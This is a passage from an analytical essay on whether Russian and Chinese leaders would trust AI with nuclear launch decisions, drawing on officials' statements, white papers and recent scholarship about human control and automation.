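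A ruler who relied on a machine would still have to trust people. Engineers would write its code, officers would maintain it, and any of them might sabotage it or add a hidden command. If his subordinates were afraid to report bad news, he might also never hear that it had failed tests. A ruler who understood this might distrust the machine as much as he distrusts his generals, which would favour Singer's prediction.

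Public evidence from Russia is mixed. In December 2024 the commander of its land-based missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". Su and colleagues report his two reasons: his forces had not fully studied even the AI they were introducing for routine tasks, and the weapons' "colossal power" required constant human attention. Better technology could overcome the first objection. In its 2026 report to the nuclear treaty conference, quoted by Kimball, Russia went further and called the role of human judgment "an immutable constant".

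Russia has also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "predictability" and "reliability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. That is a fair complaint, but leaving the terms out also lets Russia decide what its own promise means.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep such promises. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is weaker if Lewis and Tertrais are right that the Soviet Union kept a person in the system it actually built. Their point about weaker states is more persuasive, because a ruler who expects defeat has less reason to keep a pledge.

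China's 2025 white paper gives "to prevent unauthorized actions" as a reason for keeping weapons under human control. That could mean a machine firing by itself or, just as plausibly, an officer disobeying orders. A government worried about unauthorized actions would resist giving machines authority of their own, but might welcome machines that made its officers easier to control.

Centralisation could also make China's leader more dependent on software. If only he can order a launch, nobody else can decide for him before enemy weapons land. Su and colleagues cite Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, who wrote in 2020 that China could respond "within a few minutes" and retaliate before impact. Yang was describing a capability, and he does not speak for the government. But if China came to rely on that capability, its leader would have to decide in those few minutes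 from a single assessment of the attack, with little time to check it with anyone.
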